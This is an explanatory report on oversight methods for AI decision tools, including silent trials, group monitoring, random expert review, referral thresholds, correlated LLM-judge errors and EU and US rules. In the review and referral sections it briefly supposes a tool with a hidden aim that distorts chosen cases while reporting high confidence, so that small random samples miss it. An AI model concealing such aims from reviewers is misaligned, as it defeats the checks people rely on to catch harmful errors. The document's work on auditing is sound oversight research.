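In a silent trial, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions do not see the scores. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back data from the original set. In the silent trial, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

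The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, while many of the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. After the team retrained the model, the AUROC reached 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial.

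The team also compared patient groups. They report that specificity (the share of kidneys not needing surgery that the model left unflagged) was above 50% in every group, but their table gives 48% for infants with swelling only on the left. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, but only six of the girls' kidneys in the second trial needed surgery. A model with a true sensitivity of 61% would still catch all six about one time in 20, assuming the kidneys were independent.

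A silent trial is less likely to catch the error when a model was trained to predict the wrong thing. This model learned to predict whether surgeons eventually operated. If surgeons operated on some kidneys that would have recovered anyway, a model that copied their decisions would still pass the trial.

*DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, adds that silent trials can reveal broken data connections. They can also reveal that developers chose their original patients using information that only became available after the prediction. But the paper says the final test is the model's effect on care, which a silent trial cannot measure. In the NHS chest X-ray project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the AI's output during the first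 phase. This ruled out automation bias, but it also left radiologists' response to the advice untested.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of what happens to medical AI after it is built, cites a finding that hospitals have no formal guidance on how to run such trials. The review also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire models in routine use.

### Monitoring outcomes by group

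Monitoring can continue after people start to act on a tool's advice. The student lender Earnest, for instance, must test its models for unfair outcomes every year under its settlement with Massachusetts, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly audits of hiring tools.

The main difficulty is that small groups produce little data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly results from a silent deployment at a London children's hospital, which had 1,052 admissions in six months, or about 175 a month. If 80% of a tool's predictions are right, a month's data gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of admissions, the margin is about 19 points. The tool's accuracy for that group could fall from 80% to 65%, and no one could tell the fall from chance. Six months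 of data would narrow the margin to about 8 points, but patients would have received the worse predictions in the meantime.

### Random expert review

Experts can also re-examine a random sample of cases, including those where the tool raised no concern. The review of red alerts at Penda Health did not include those cases.

Suppose a tool makes a harmful error in 2% of cases. The chance that 149 randomly chosen cases contain no such error is:

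0.98¹⁴⁹ = 4.9%

If reviewers find no harmful errors in 149 cases, the hospital can rule out a harmful-error rate above 2% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit. If the reviewers find one error in the 149 cases, the upper limit rises to about 3.1%.

This assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they recognise only half, the same clean sample rules out only rates above 4%. If they share the tool's bias, perhaps by also taking frequent emergency department visitors less seriously, a larger sample will not help.

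Finding no errors in a sample of 149 cases is almost no evidence against an error that affects one case in 10,000, because the sample has a 1.5% chance of including such a case. A hospital with 50,000 visits a year would have about five such cases. If it reviewed 149 cases every week, it would have a 54% chance of seeing at least one within a year.

Errors are much easier to find when auditors have good reason to suspect which patients they affect. Suppose all the errors fall on a type of patient who makes up one visit in 1,000, and the tool errs on 10% of those patients. A random sample of 29 of them would have a 95% chance of including an error. Sampling this way suits a suspected bias better than a concealed aim, because an auditor looking for a concealed aim may not know which patients to choose.

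Most police forces in England and Wales did not complete the required checks of 1% of their face searches. Even full compliance would give small samples. If the 43 forces ran all of the UK's monthly searches, the average force would check about six records a month and take two years to reach 149.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A tool can handle routine cases alone and refer uncertain ones to a person. The EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on, unless its designers have built in a way to hand over the case.

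The simplest rule is to refer cases in which the model has low confidence. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead estimating the chance that help would improve the answer. Referring a case to a doctor wastes her time if she would do no better than the model, however uncertain the model is. The paper proves that the best policy refers every case in which this chance of improvement is above some threshold.

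The threshold is hard to set because nobody learns whether help would have improved the cases the tool kept. Kiyani and colleagues' method therefore also refers a small random share of the cases below the threshold.

Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases. It refers to a person the 200 above a threshold and a random 5% of the 800 below it, which is 40. The person improves the answer in 120 of the 200 and in four of the 40. At that second rate, a person would improve about 80 of the 800 cases below the threshold, and the tool did not refer about 76 of those. It therefore missed about 76 of the 200 cases (120 plus 80) that a person would have improved, or 38%. If the hospital will accept missing at most 10%, it has to lower the threshold.

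The method adjusts the threshold case by case. An unhelpful referral leaves it unchanged. A helpful referral from above the threshold raises it slightly, but one from the random share lowers it a lot, because it represents many similar cases that the tool kept. With a 10% target and a 5% random share, the threshold falls 170 times as far after a helpful random referral as it rises after a helpful one from above the threshold.

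Researchers compared their method for deciding when to ask for help with Gemini 2.5 Flash's own decisions on diagnosis, mathematics, planning and database questions. Their method asked much less often and missed a similar or smaller share of the cases in which help mattered. The tests used existing datasets, so they do not show how well a busy doctor would handle the referrals.

Referral works best against random errors in cases the tool marks as uncertain. A biased tool can report high confidence in wrong results for a whole group, and a tool with a hidden aim could do the same in the cases it distorts. Reviewing a random share of cases gives some protection because they are chosen regardless of score, but a small random sample will usually miss a rare error.

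### Withholding borderline advice

Even accurate advice can make decisions worse if people expect to be blamed for ignoring it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who faces an extra penalty if she goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

Suppose an unnecessary test costs 1 and a missed illness costs 9. A doctor should order the test when the risk of illness is above:

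1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

If the AI recommends the test, she may expect extra blame, equivalent to a cost of 10, for skipping it and missing an illness. Her threshold then falls to:

1 / (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%

Suppose a doctor considers both the AI's advice and her own examination, and puts a patient's risk at 7%. She orders a test because of the threat of blame, though she would otherwise have judged it unnecessary. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some circumstances, any recommendation policy leads to worse decisions than no advice.

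One proposed safeguard is for the tool to withhold its advice in borderline cases. A borderline score is weak evidence about which decision is right, so the doctor loses little information, and she can use her own judgment without fear of contradicting a recommendation. If she already used the scores perfectly, withholding them would only make her decisions worse.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested the idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. The participant knew which job the applicant wanted, and the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, one of five. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of the decisions right.

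| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for each personality type | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on two types | 78.8% |
| Best prediction for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| The same, but silent on two types | 80.1% |

Withholding advice improved performance by 2.6 percentage points in the first comparison. In the second, the group whose tool gave no advice on two personality types did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bigger improvement came from changing the advice about one personality type. At least half of the applicants of that type were good, but only because some were engineers. Participants already knew that every engineer was good, so they needed advice about the non-engineers.

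The experiment therefore supports designing advice around what people do not know more strongly than it supports withholding advice. The task was also unusually easy because participants could see a chart of how job, personality type and ability were related. Real employers have to estimate these relationships, often without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

### A second model and shared errors

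A second model can check every case cheaply, but models often make the same errors, and recent tests suggest that the most capable ones still do.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

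effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For three judges, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The models also made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If two models are each wrong in 8% of cases, independent errors would coincide in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, the errors coincide in about 4.9% of cases, so the second model repeats about 60% of the first one's errors.

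Adding five weaker open models to a group of six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok. A weaker model may be more useful for raising doubts than for voting, because its errors differ more from those of the leading models, but it would also raise more false alarms.

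Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found similar evidence in medicine when they gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, most of them with X-rays or other scans. All seven failed the same 11 cases. If the systems had failed independently, about six such cases would have been expected. On one hip image, all seven missed the same second fracture. The test probably exaggerates how often systems fail together in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose cases they expected to mislead AI. One author works for a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases.

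In hiring, shared errors can exclude the same people from every employer. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions and found that the models' departures from human ratings were highly correlated. They then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants received no interviews when each employer used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so not every exclusion was an error, but applying to a second employer gave them much less of a fresh chance than one might expect.

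Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built to make such judgments. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one specialised model.

Test scores can also overstate a model's ability to detect errors in clinical notes. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of notes, one with an error and one without. Models often gave both notes the same verdict, even when they had located the relevant text. If half the notes contain an error, a model that flags every note has a sensitivity of 100% and is correct on half its flags, so its F1 score is 0.67 even though it cannot tell the notes apart.

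Human reviewers may also make some of the same errors as the tool. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that people and models fail for different reasons. For example, doctors get tired, and models are sensitive to the order of information. But a model trained on text written by people may learn the same mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. The paper recommends testing both on the same cases, which would show a hospital how many of the tool's errors its staff would catch.

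### Appeal by the person affected

The person affected sometimes has information that the tool and its users lack. In the Kentucky face recognition case, for example, Alain Vizcay Osorio could show that he had not been at the bank.

An appeal depends on the person knowing about the decision and having evidence against it. A patient who waits too long may not know that a score put her low in the queue. Appeals also come after the decision, which is too late for someone who needed treatment within the hour.

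The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of bias because some people are more likely to appeal than others. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 250 people in each of two groups. If 20% of one group and 4% of the other appeal, and every appeal succeeds, the lender sees 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. It might conclude that its tool treats the first group worse, even though it wrongly refused the same number of people in each. An institution should investigate successful appeals for faults that could affect other people, but it needs a random sample to estimate how common those faults are.

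### What the law requires

The high-risk category of the EU's AI Act includes AI used for recruitment, individual credit scoring, emergency patient triage and some kinds of biometric identification. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice problems, and override or stop them. It also specifically mentions automation bias. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, concludes that oversight is a formality unless it offers a genuine alternative to the system's output.

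For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. A close resemblance may still mislead both of them if they see the same pictures.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where they control them, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The article does not require a silent trial or set a minimum sample for expert review.

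These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation would help someone appeal, but like a US lender's reasons for refusing credit, it would not reveal a pattern of errors across many people.

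In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on those recommendations. Tools that analyse X-rays or advise patients directly therefore do not qualify. Software can qualify even if professionals do not actually review its reasoning, because the exemption depends on what the software is designed to let them do.

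The act also lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan for a device, which allows the manufacturer to update the model within the plan's limits without a new application for each change. This makes faults easier to fix, but a hospital's earlier local tests may not apply to the new version. Even a change in image format made the Toronto model useless, so a hospital has good reason to repeat a short silent trial after a major update.

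### The case against mandated human review

Critics of mandatory human review argue that it can make an unsafe system look safe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that adding a human reviewer is unlikely to prevent harm by itself and should not let an organisation avoid responsibility for the system. It gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, used to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool.

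Reviewers can also make decisions worse. Barot describes a study in which psychiatric clinicians did about equally well with and without AI recommendations, but the AI alone did better than either. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its advice did worse than those who did not. In another experiment, people who received risk scores for criminal defendants made poorer predictions than the algorithm and amplified its bias. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 papers comparing people, algorithms, and people with algorithmic help, in which the combination did best in only 16 papers.

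These results are a strong reason not to assume that review works, but a weaker reason to abolish it, because many of the studies measure average accuracy, while a reviewer's main value may be in preventing a few serious errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 12 of those errors but overturns 19 correct recommendations, so the total number of errors rises by seven. If each error she corrects would have done twice as much harm as each one she introduces, the review still reduces total harm.

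Reviewers sometimes reject an AI's recommendation. Barot cites experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes rejected its forecasts, even though human forecasts were worse. In the hiring game, participants often correctly overrode the algorithm when they knew an applicant was an engineer. At Kenwood High School, security staff cancelled the false gun alert.

Human review is worth keeping where reviewers have information the tool lacks, enough time and authority to use it, and protection from blame for reasonable disagreement. To check whether its reviewers help, an institution can record their opinions before they see the AI's advice, or add cases with known errors to their work and count how many they catch. The AI Act's rules on competence, training and authority cover some of these conditions, but do not require deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers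 catch.
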